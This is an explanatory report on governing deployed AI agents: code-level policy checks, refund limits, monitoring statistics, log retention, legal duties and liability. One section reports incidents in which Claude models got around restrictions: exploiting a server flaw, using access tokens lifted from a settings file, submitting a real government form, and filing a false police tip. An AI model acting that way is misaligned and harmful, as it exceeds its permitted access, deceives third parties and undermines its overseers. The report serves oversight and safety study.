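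Their method of counting risk is a bigger problem, because it can miss a risky step that isn't the last one. An organisation sets a budget for the expected total score of all its tasks, and each task contributes only the score of its last step, on the reasoning that every score already takes the path into account. Suppose an agent reads the file labelled 4, emails a supplier, and then writes a summary for its manager. If the engine blocks only steps that score 0.9 or more, the email goes out with a score of 0.8. The summary sends nothing outside, so it scores 0, and the task adds nothing to the total.

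If the engine had blocked at 0.7, the task would have ended at the email and added 0.8, although no data had left the company. The budget would thus omit a risk the company took and include one the engine prevented. Counting the highest score among the actions that ran would give 0.8 in the first case and 0 in the second.

### Several refunds that each pass

In a prompt, the shop's $100 limit can stay vague. To write it as code, somebody has to decide whether it means $100 per refund, per order or per customer, and over what period. Suppose the shop decides that unapproved refunds to one customer may total at most $100 in 30 days:

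| Proposed refund | Unapproved total before | Total if paid | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $64 for a kettle | $0 | $64 | Allow |
| $30 for a whisk | $64 | $94 | Allow |
| $25 for a ladle | $94 | $119 | Ask a supervisor |
| $180 for a coffee machine | $94 | $274 | Ask a supervisor |
| $20 on another customer's order | $94 | not relevant | Block |

If the system checked only single amounts, it would have paid the first three refunds, $119 in all, without asking for approval. Checking the running total catches the ladle refund. If the customer came back a week later, the path of the new conversation would not contain the earlier refunds, so the total must be in the shared information, Σ. The refund code should also check and update the total in one database operation. Kyvvu's engine lets its shared information lag slightly, and Kaptein and colleagues say it may miss violations when many agents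 run at once.

The last row is a block because a supervisor's approval wouldn't solve the problem. In AgentBound, a person's approval can satisfy a requirement for review, but it can't extend what the agent may do. Kaul and colleagues also use refunds to show why permission isn't enough. An agent may have valid permission to issue a refund of that size, but the case may still need the customer's consent, or the company may have temporarily suspended refunds.

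An approval should cover one order and one amount, and the code should compare them with the call that finally runs. The approval should also lapse if the tool changes while the call is waiting, as it did in Kim and Kang's experiment.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules a check of this kind can enforce without ever blocking a permitted action. Every breach has to happen at an identifiable step, and the code has to recognise that step from the actions so far. A cap on total payments qualifies. The check needs one counter per recipient and period, and it tests whether

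paid so far + proposed amount ≤ cap

Blocking individual steps can't enforce a duty to do something later. If the shop's rule is that every refund must lead to a confirmation email, no single step breaks it. By the time the email is clearly missing, the shop has already paid the refund, and blocking refunds in advance would also stop those that an email would have followed. The simplest solution is to have the refund function send the email itself, so the model doesn't decide whether to send it.

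### What enforcement prevented, and the tasks it cost

Several groups of researchers have measured how well checks written in code work on whole tasks. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduced a small language for writing rules, each with a trigger, conditions and a response. It was tested on several agents, including simulated household robots. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) added ordinary input checks to the tools in three benchmarks. Reddy and colleagues used four checks on the airline benchmark.

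*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) added a planning stage. The agent first writes its plan as a kind of flowchart, and a program tries to prove that every route through it obeys the rules. A monitor then checks each call as it happens. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can use the plan to find an alternative.

In the table, each arrow runs from the system without enforcement to the system with it:

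| Study | Task and model | Tasks that broke a rule | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentSpec* | Household robot | Up to 79% in one hazard category → 0% | 59% → 54% (safe tasks) |
| Hong and colleagues | Airline, GPT-5 | 20% → 0% | 68% → 70% |
| Hong and colleagues | In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% → 0% | 59% → 72% |
| Hong and colleagues | Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% → 0% | 59% → 67% |
| Reddy and colleagues | Airline, GPT-4o-mini | Not measured | 30% → 42% |
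| Reddy and colleagues | Airline, GPT-5.2 | Not measured | 61% → 72% |
| He and colleagues | Airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% → 0% | 64% → 88% |
| He and colleagues | Files and documents, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44% → 0% | 30% → 19% |

The zero violation counts show only that the checks worked as programmed on the rules somebody had programmed. Hong et al. counted violations with the same checks that block them, so the result had to be zero, as they acknowledge. He et al. also measured violations against rules they had written, and they corrected some of those rules while auditing the results. Neither count would reveal violations of rules that nobody wrote down or that somebody translated badly.

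The right-hand column is more informative because task completion rose in six of the eight rows, whereas people often assume that enforcement reduces it. Chance could explain Hong and colleagues' small gain on the airline tasks. A forbidden cancellation usually makes the task fail, so blocking it gives the agent another chance, and the agent can see from the error message what was wrong. Reddy and colleagues did not test how much of their gain came from the message and how much from the block.

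Completion fell on the file tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 of 43 without enforcement but broke a rule in eight of those 13. With Soteria it completed eight and broke no rules. Whether that is a loss depends on how much the company cares about the rules, one of which required the agent to reread every file it had written. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) counts a task as safely completed only if the agent took the expected safe action and no unsafe one, so a system that blocks everything scores zero.

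Most of Soteria's effect on violations came from the monitor. On the airline tasks, agents using GPT-5.4-mini committed 13 violations with an unchecked plan, 12 after the researchers added proofs and reusable sub-plans, and none after they added the monitor. With Gemini 3 Flash, the counts were 27, 22 and zero. The benefit of planning for task completion is less certain than it appears from the table. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller planning budget, Soteria completed 50.8% of tasks without a violation and AgentSpec completed 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

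A check in code can also be wrong almost every time it blocks a call. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the correct solution to the task. Their check on cancellations blocked 161 calls, all correctly. Their check on baggage blocked 42 calls, but the agent should have made 40 of them. Nearly all the improvement came from the cancellation check.

Extra checks made no measurable improvement on a retail version of the benchmark, where the tools already enforce most rules. The number of completed runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64, largely because a programming error blocked corrected calls that the tools would have accepted.

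IBM's policy layer for its CUGA agent appears to produce even larger gains. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the layer raised success on two business benchmarks by 15 to 38 percentage points. The paper also demonstrates that the layer can block requests and require human approval. But the five policies behind the detailed results on one benchmark were instructions added to the prompt and warnings added to tool descriptions, and the researchers did not count violations. The results support giving a model the right instructions at the right moment, but they do not show how much the blocking and approval steps contribute.

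### Delay, money and work

Simple checks take almost no time. *AgentWall* (2026), a safety layer for agents on personal computers, averaged 0.2 milliseconds per decision in a small test. AgentSpec took 1 to 3 milliseconds to evaluate its conditions, in agents whose tasks took 10 to 25 seconds.

Enforcement methods that call a model take more time, money or tokens. Soteria's planning added 0.4 to 2.7 seconds to a typical turn, depending on the model, and up to 8 seconds to some turns. An airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.80 instead of $0.32. IBM's added instructions multiplied token use by about 1.5 to 3.3.

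Somebody also has to write the rules. He and colleagues spent a few hours on each benchmark, mostly reading the policy and checking rules that a model had drafted, and ended up with 24 to 41 rules. A shop could manage that much work, but a real company's policies are probably longer and less tidy.

Letting a model draft the rules on its own is riskier. In the AgentSpec experiments, rules written by OpenAI's 2024 model o1 caught 87% of risky programs and 96% of hazardous robot tasks. But one rule banned the robot from pouring any liquid, which would also stop it from watering a plant.

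### Rules that code cannot check

Hong and colleagues sorted 126 requirements from their three benchmarks and judged that code could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. All but five of those needed only simple measures, such as checking a tool's inputs or showing a fixed confirmation message. This share probably wouldn't hold for a general assistant, because the three agents had narrow jobs and a model wrote the medical rules. Of the 80 safety benchmarks they reviewed, only seven had rules precise enough to verify.

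The remaining 33 requirements concerned tone, invented facts, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. Sycophancy and bad advice belong in the same group. If a customer hopes a dented pressure cooker is still safe, the assistant can agree without calling a tool, so the check in the refund function never runs.

Sometimes a company can replace a vague rule with a cruder one that code can test. In the airline benchmark, the agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer has typed the word "compensation". This check would also refuse a customer who asks for "something for my trouble", so the company has to decide whether it would rather refuse some valid requests or let the agent sometimes offer compensation unasked.

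Otherwise, the shop needs a model to judge the messages, and such models make mistakes. When He and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 judge its own proposed calls on the airline tasks, it committed 11 violations, as many as without a judge. In Huyut's simulated bank, a reviewer running on the same model reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

A company can make a judge stricter, but Ray shows that, for a given amount of information, each rate of missed violations has a lowest possible rate of false alarms. Adding another layer that uses the same information cannot reduce false alarms below that limit. These rates matter because bad messages are rare. If 20 of the shop's 10,000 messages a month contain dangerous advice, a judge that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would catch 18 bad messages and flag about 200 harmless ones.

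### Labels, approvals and failures of the check itself

A check depends on the data it reads, which may be wrong or incomplete. In the email policy, the score is right only if the file was labelled correctly. If the customer list is labelled 0 instead of 4, the email scores 0 and passes, and the log shows a correct decision. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that a policy engine compares existing fields and does not create them. The refund code can read from the order record that a customer paid $64 for a kettle, but not whether the kettle was cracked.

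Human approval can cover some of these gaps if the reviewer has time to look. At a minute each, 400 approvals would take a supervisor six hours and forty minutes. Kaptein and colleagues argue, but do not measure, that a reviewer given a lot of text to read under time pressure may approve requests without properly checking them.

In the AgentSpec experiments, the rules flagged 333 programs for inspection, and the researchers judged 58 of them harmless. These figures give some idea of a supervisor's workload. But the researchers were studying risky code and had good reason to be careful, so the experiments don't show how well a tired supervisor would do.

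In practice, the system should ask for approval less often and show the reviewer more information when it does. Under guidance reported by Help Net Security, a person would review every high-impact action, however confident the system is, while low-impact actions would run without review when confidence is high. The shop's supervisor would need to see the order, the earlier refunds and the reason for the pause, as well as the amount.

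*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a proposed benchmark for robots, includes the delay before a person can intervene as one of its seven measures of governance. It keeps these measures separate from task success because a robot can finish a job by using something it had no permission to use. The researchers also accept that a well-governed robot may sometimes complete less.

The check can also fail. Reddy and colleagues' checks let a call through if they crash, which avoids blocking legitimate work. Kaptein and colleagues argue that an engine should block everything when it is unavailable, at least where the law requires control. For refunds, blocking is the better default because the shop can have customers wait for a person.

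Kaptein and colleagues advise first running a new policy in a mode that records its verdicts without acting on them. This would probably have exposed the faulty baggage check. Such a trial is less useful for predicting how many tasks the system will complete because, as Ray points out, blocking changes what the agent proposes next. In one of the airline tasks, the agent kept responding to rejections with new attempts that the check also rejected, and it failed all five runs.

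### When the host exposes only logs

All of this assumes that the deployer can run code between the model proposing an action and the action being carried out. A company that uses an agent on another firm's platform may receive only a log afterwards. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a check that returns the same result on a finished log as it would have before each call, so the company can find out which actions broke its rules. Kaptein and colleagues accept this as a fallback, but it can't satisfy a requirement to prevent violations.

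This matters more when the company can't reverse an action. The shop might recover a mistaken refund the next morning, but it can't recall an email containing customers' addresses.

The shop may still be able to enforce some rules itself when its agent runs on someone else's platform. If the agent issues refunds by calling a function on the shop's own servers, the shop can put the $100 check and the running total in that function. Neither check covers tools that the host runs, and the shop can only choose which of those to switch on.

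## Monitoring after release and assigning responsibility

A check in the refund function stops only mistakes that somebody foresaw and wrote a rule for. To find others, such as bad advice about a damaged pressure cooker or a refund on the wrong order, the shop has to review what the assistant has already done.

### What to observe

The basic record is the execution trace, the ordered list of model calls, tool calls and results for one request. In the cracked kettle example, the trace would run from the assembled context to the final message to the customer. If complaints double in a week, staff can group the traces by the configuration identifier recorded in each and see whether the rise began with a new prompt, a new edition of the manual or neither. Staff need the trace as well as the conversation because agents' messages sometimes deny actions that were logged.

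A program can check every refund above $100 against the list of approvals each night, so the shop doesn't need to sample those. Finding bad advice takes judgement, so somebody has to read conversations. A random sample gives a fair estimate of how often the advice is bad. Reading only the angry conversations finds more problems per hour but can't be used to estimate the overall rate.

Customers' requests also change over time, which makes samples hard to interpret. More conversations involve unwanted gifts in January than in October, so a rise in mistakes may come from harder requests. Repeating the same 30 test requests every night rules out that explanation, but it detects changes only on those requests. Complaints cover questions nobody thought to test, but they are less likely to reveal mistakes in the customer's favor. A customer who is wrongly refused $64 will probably write in, while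 one who receives $64 too much probably won't.

### Noticing a rise from 1% to 2%

Suppose the assistant has long broken some rule of judgement in 1% of conversations, and an update raises the rate to 2%. Reviewers read n randomly chosen conversations a month and raise an alarm if they find at least c violations. The shop picks the smallest c that keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less:

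P( X ≥ c | rate = 1% ) ≤ 0.05

X is the number of violations in the sample, which follows a binomial distribution. The table gives the result for four sample sizes:

| Conversations read | Alarm at | False alarm if the rate is still 1% | Alarm if the rate is now 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 violations | 2% | 14% |
| 300 | 7 | 3% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 16 | 5% | 85% |
| 2,000 | 29 | 3% | 97% |

The shop needs to read about 1,000 conversations a month to have a good chance of noticing the doubling, which takes 50 hours at three minutes each. With a sample of 100, it would miss the doubling about six times out of seven, though it would catch a rise to 10% more than 99% of the time.

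The required sample is usually larger. If the shop also has to estimate the old rate from a sample, it needs about 1,800 conversations from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If reviewers wrongly flag 1% of harmless conversations, the rise appears to be from 2% to 3%, and the sample has to be about 80% larger.

Rules that apply to few requests take the longest to check. With 5,000 large refund requests a year, the shop would wait about ten weeks for 1,000 of them, even if its staff read every one. This is a good reason to write rules that a program can check wherever possible.

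Another option is to watch the mix of actions, which may shift before violations become common. de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, propose a measure for this:

M₂ = 1 − D( observed, expected ) / log 2

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. M₂ is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. Suppose 60% of the shop's conversations normally end in a refund, 30% in an answer and 10% with a supervisor, and after an update the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. M₂ falls only to 0.984, but in a sample of 400 conversations chance alone would typically lower it by about 0.001, so the change is real and somebody should find out why.

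In a simulation, this measure raised an alarm a median of 65 steps before a violation became observable, compared with 12 steps for a monitor that counted forbidden actions. The researchers designed the drift so that harmless actions shifted first, which nearly guaranteed this result. The measure also misses harm that leaves the shares unchanged, such as refunds that go to the wrong people.

### What Anthropic's logs showed, and when

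A complete log helps only if somebody searches it for the right thing. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude models, running as agents with web tools, had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. Anthropic was both provider and deployer, so it had better access to the traces than most companies will have.

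Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes three incidents. When a university's analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there. Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from the settings file of a local government's property map and queried the map's server directly for data that normally costs money. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy either failed to load or the model closed it. Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", which *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) explains as working around a restriction instead of stopping.

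The best-documented case involves Claude Haiku 4.5, which was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police form for tips about an unsolved murder. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description nearby, although the page described no suspect, and submitted the form. Combining the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* with The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* gives this sequence:

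| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 18, 11:27 p.m. | Claude submits the tip; it is marked as spam and never reaches investigators |
| September 28 | Anthropic discovers the submission and ends the automated test |
| October 7 | Anthropic tells the police, who find the tip in their own records |
| October 9 | Anthropic publishes its report |

ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports that Anthropic notified the police on October 8, after technical checks. By the police's dates, this was 81 days after the tip, and for 72 of those days Anthropic had the evidence in its logs but did not know about it. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". They also had a record, but did not know an AI model had written the tip until Anthropic told them.

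A monitor that looked only for broken rules would probably have passed the trace. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. Adding that rule might not have been enough. In a separate evaluation, Anthropic told the same model to stop before the final submission, and it still submitted several times, apparently expecting another confirmation page.

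The order in which Anthropic searched its logs probably explains much of the delay. According to ITmedia, the review began in July with cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet connection, and later widened to tests that deliberately used the live web. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the first part, in which a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases where Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, which included a fourth case from January. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

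Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed these and found the same four cases and no others as severe. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have less than a one in 100,000 chance of including any of the four. Finding such rare events therefore requires a targeted search, which depends on somebody having guessed what to look for.

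Anthropic also does some monitoring before an action takes place. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment, then blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. It is unclear whether the police form would have triggered the classifier, because that test was meant to use the web. By October the company had added further measures, which blocked every reported case when Anthropic tested them. This test was not hard to pass, because Anthropic already knew about those cases. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that the measures work reliably, but announced no change to web access in its customers' products.

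### Privacy and how long to keep traces

The fourth cybersecurity case came to light more than six months after it happened, so a company that deleted its traces after six months would have missed it. But traces of customer conversations contain names, addresses and whatever else people type, which for a kitchen shop includes accounts of burns and allergies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect only the personal data necessary for their purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary.

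The shop can reduce this conflict by keeping different parts of its records for different periods. It might keep the action record, with the order number, tool, amount, approval and configuration, for as long as it keeps its accounts. It could delete the full text of ordinary conversations after 90 days and keep only flagged ones and a sample with names removed. But staff who discover a new kind of mistake in June then couldn't search all of January's conversations for it.

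Deleting the shop's copy of a conversation may not delete every copy, because the model provider and the supplier of a tool may each have logged part of it. Lin criticises policies that treat "the AI" as a single place where data goes, and proposes asking where each layer stores data, who can read it, how long it lasts and whether anyone may reuse it for training. The answers can change without the deployer's consent. In May 2025 a US court hearing the New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order stayed in force for new conversations until that September. A shop should therefore be careful about promising customers a deletion date that depends on another company.

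### Duties to monitor and report

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed duties. They apply to high-risk systems:

| Who | Duty | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically | 12 |
| Provider and deployer | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period | 19 and 26 |
| Deployer | Monitor the system in use; suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if it may pose a risk | 26 |
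| Provider | Run a post-market monitoring plan that collects and analyses data on performance throughout the system's life | 72 |
| Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities | 73 |

A serious incident includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes a likely link to the system, and at most 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread breach or a disruption of critical infrastructure. Because the high-risk rules were postponed, these requirements have little practical effect on stand-alone systems before December 2, 2027.

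The 15 days run from when the provider becomes aware of the event, not from the event itself. The Philadelphia tip would not fall under these rules, but it is a useful test of them. Anthropic told the police after 81 days, nine days after discovering the tip, so a 15-day limit would not have shortened the wait. Only the duty to monitor could have shortened the 72 days before discovery, and the Act lets the provider decide how closely to monitor, in proportion to the risk.

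Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026. However, a provider may learn of an incident in a customer's system only if the customer reports it.

Elsewhere, most of the relevant texts are voluntary. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can access, name the people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and give users enough information to use it responsibly. In the US, the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for monitoring plans after deployment that cover user feedback, appeals, incident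 response, changes and shutting a system down. NIST has since started an initiative on standards for AI agents. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues group this initiative with Singapore's framework as a move towards monitoring agents while they run.

US supervisors have long expected banks to validate and monitor the models they use for decisions such as lending, but their revised guidance of April 2026, SR 26-2, excludes generative AI. The guidance therefore covers a bank's scoring formula but not an assistant built on a language model that explains the score to customers. General requirements on safe operation and consumer protection still apply to both. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues cite SR 26-2 as a basis for monitoring populations of agents, but it is a much weaker basis for monitoring agents built on language models than for monitoring conventional credit models.

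### Who answers for a mistake

An early case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares after a grandmother died. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. The reply linked to another page on the site that excluded claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

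Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, Moffatt. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the claim. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to know that one part was accurate and another was not. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chat, so nobody had to reconstruct what the chatbot had written.

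The small claims tribunal's ruling does not bind other courts, and the tribunal did not have to decide whether a supplier should reimburse the airline. But California has adopted a similar rule by statute, in force since January 2026. A company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that it took reasonable care or that somebody else was at fault.

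Suppliers can also face claims directly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen candidates. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it the task of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 the court allowed age discrimination claims to proceed on behalf of a wider group, but neither ruling found that the software discriminated.

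The user's conduct mattered in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided for the company in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host was accused of embezzlement. The journalist had seen warnings that the system could be wrong, quickly checked the claim and did not believe it. Moffatt had no comparable warning and lost money by relying on the airline chatbot's answer. A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" may therefore help a model provider more than it helps a business that answers questions about its own policy.

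These cases suggest that the organisation facing the customer will usually have to answer first, and can then try to recover the cost from others. Suppose the supplier of the shop's refund tool changes a default, so that refunds go out as store credit unless the call specifies otherwise. The model leaves the setting out, as it always has, and 300 customers receive credit they did not want. Each party can see only part of what happened:

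| Party | What it can see | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | A valid tool request, if it keeps logs at all | Train the model to fill in settings that matter |
| Shop | The call, the result and the complaints | Make the setting mandatory; test the tool after updates |
| Tool supplier | The new default and the calls it received | Give notice of the change |
| Customer | The message and the credit | Report it |

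The customers would claim against the shop. To recover the cost from the supplier, the shop would need to prove when the default changed, and that evidence is on the supplier's server. The shop's contract with the supplier should therefore require notice of changes, a minimum period for keeping logs and access to them after an incident. For high-risk systems, the AI Act will require the provider to have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. Most free and open-source tools are exempt, which leaves a considerable gap because many agent tools are open source.

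The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will help some people injured by products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, makes manufacturers of defective components liable along with the maker of the whole product, and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. It covers injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial loss. It would apply if a defective assistant's bad advice led to a burn, but not if it led to unwanted store credit.

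### When every part passes its own check

Dividing responsibility by component assumes that a bad outcome has a faulty component behind it. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, who work at the AI lab of the bank Santander, give a counterexample from lending. Each of several automated components scores an applicant like this:

score = estimated creditworthiness − λ × uncertainty

The factor λ sets how heavily the component penalises uncertainty. Suppose two groups have the same average true creditworthiness, 0.5, but one has a long credit history (uncertainty 0.30) and the other a short one (0.65). With λ at 0.3, their average scores are about 0.41 and 0.31, so a cut-off of 0.35 would approve the typical applicant in the first group and reject the equally creditworthy one in the second. The check on each component would miss this, because it tests only whether applicants with the same score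 get the same decision, which they always do.

In the simulation, 200 such components received a shared signal about the bank's losses and gradually became more cautious. The gap in approval rates between the groups grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, though no component violated a local check. When the researchers added a monitor on the total, which restricted the most cautious components and corrected the others, the gap stayed at 5.2 points, just above their chosen limit of 5.

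The example proves that passing every local check doesn't guarantee an acceptable total. It doesn't show how often banks have this problem. The local check was also weak, since a reviewer who looked at the penalty for uncertainty might have objected before any simulation ran. The monitor measured the gap exactly, whereas a real lender often has poor data on which group an applicant belongs to.

Still, somebody has to be responsible for the combined result. The paper proposes that the business unit own the agents and the outcomes for customers, that a separate risk team challenge its measurements, that internal auditors test both, and that the board stay accountable. It also calls for regular exercises on realistic cases, because an analyst who has not judged a loan for years can't usefully review an agent that does. In the kitchen shop, one person could be responsible for comparing refund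 rates between new and long-standing customers, because a difference that arises only from the refund code and the fraud check together wouldn't show up in either one alone.

### Assessors inside the laboratories

A deployer can't inspect its model provider, so it depends on outsiders who can. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to that of its employees. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received company computers, office space and roughly the tools that Anthropic's risk assessors use. METR can publish on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, but Anthropic can remove limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

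UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports, citing TechCrunch, that METR is also allowed to describe publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. Assessors at a middle level see less than METR but can publish without approval. Those at the lowest level, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

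OpenAI has promised to introduce a similar approach, according to UA.News. Both companies signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, as did Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI.

METR's earlier *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, under terms that let Anthropic redact anything not already public. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said they protected commercial secrets and avoided giving others a road map for going faster, and that the assessment was separate from the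 new embedded scheme.

METR still disagreed with Anthropic publicly under the terms. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can see that the two organisations disagree, but have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

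Anthropic's scheme covers the company's own models and practices. It doesn't give anyone access to the shop's prompt, the supplier's refund tool or the notes in the assistant's memory, so the shop still has to monitor those itself.

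## Pre-deployment benchmarks compared with governance at deployment

When the kitchen shop chooses a model, it has not yet seen how that model handles its customers. It usually has published benchmark scores, but researchers disagree about how much a deployer can learn from them about its own system.

### What a test of the model alone can establish

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that these scores cannot support claims about deployed behaviour. In their example of the two clinics, the weights, M, and the setting, C, are the same, but the second clinic's scaffolding, S₂, makes the model ask for missing details and the first clinic's, S₁, does not. If T(M) is the score from a test of the model alone, then

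f(M, S₁, C) ≠ f(M, S₂, C), but T(M) is the same for both

Somebody who knows only T(M) therefore can't tell which clinic's system will withhold advice when it has no allergy list. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when different values of it fit the same data equally well. Asking the model more questions would not help, because both clinics would get the same longer list of results.

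The argument is valid, but it proves only that the model does not settle behaviour. Model tests can still be informative, depending on how far behaviour moves when the surroundings change:

| f(M, S, C) − T(M) | ≤ δ

Suppose a model breaks a rule on 3% of test questions. If the harnesses and uses the shop is considering shift this rate by at most 2 points, the shop can expect a rate between 1% and 5%, which is a useful forecast. If they can shift it by 15 points, the range is 0% to 18%. Two of the three set-ups that Gringras compared with direct prompting averaged within 2 points of it, so model scores carried over fairly well to those set-ups, although scores for some individual models and benchmarks shifted more.

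Non-identifiability also affects tests of complete systems, because the configuration and the customers' questions can change after the test. Nobody can test every combination, so every approach to testing requires judging which differences are small enough to ignore.

Vishwarupe and colleagues add a rule about which claims a piece of evidence can support. For example, evidence about single responses is enough for a claim about single responses, but gives "only an upper bound" for claims about a deployed system. The upper bound does not hold in general, because a harness can improve on the bare model, as the prompt about verification did for Claude in their own experiment.

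### An audit of sixteen benchmarks

To find out what benchmarks measure, Vishwarupe and colleagues had two outside coders examine the documentation of 16 of them. The coders scored each benchmark on eight features of interaction, giving 0 if it ignored the feature, 1 if it covered the feature partly or incidentally, and 2 if it explicitly measured it. Adding up the published scores gives these counts:

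| Feature | Benchmarks with any credit | Benchmarks with full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Handling an unclear request | 6 | 1 |
| Letting the user steer the method | 1 | 0 |
| Helping the user check the answer | 0 | 0 |
| Keeping track over several turns | 7 | 4 |
| Building a shared understanding | 6 | 2 |
| Sharing the work of correcting misunderstandings | 2 | 1 |
| Adapting to a particular user | 2 | 1 |
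| Realistic workflow and oversight | 11 | 1 |

The coders agreed on 120 of the 128 scores. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when coders always agree, was 0.87.

None of the benchmarks scored whether an answer helps the user check it, for instance by citing a source or stating an assumption. If the shop's assistant quotes the relevant paragraph of the returns policy, a customer can notice if the answer doesn't match it. A benchmark that scores only correctness gives no credit for the quotation.

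Drawing tasks from real conversations does not solve this. WildBench took 1,024 tasks from more than a million chat logs, but it scores a single response to each task, so it received partial credit on two features and no credit on the other six.

None of the 16 benchmarks received credit for checking answers, but that result depends on a tie-break. One coder gave HELM, a broad suite of tests, a point for its explanation metrics, and the other gave it none. The researchers resolved doubtful cases by using the lower score. They describe this as conservative, but it makes a finding of absence more likely. Some other scores also look debatable. For example, MMLU-Pro received a point for realistic workflow, although it is a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Even so, if HELM had received the disputed point, the other 15 benchmarks would still have had none for checking answers.

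One objection that Vishwarupe and colleagues address is that only tests of models give results that laboratories can compare, because every deployment is different. They agree that comparison matters and propose running every model in the same few fixed scaffolds, which are unlikely to include the shop's own harness.

The original audit covered ten benchmarks, plus one that tests models used as judges, and critics might also call that sample too small. The researchers added five more, including HELM and MMLU-Pro, and found the same pattern. They chose all 16 for their influence or relevance, so the audit is better evidence about well-known benchmarks than about the whole field.

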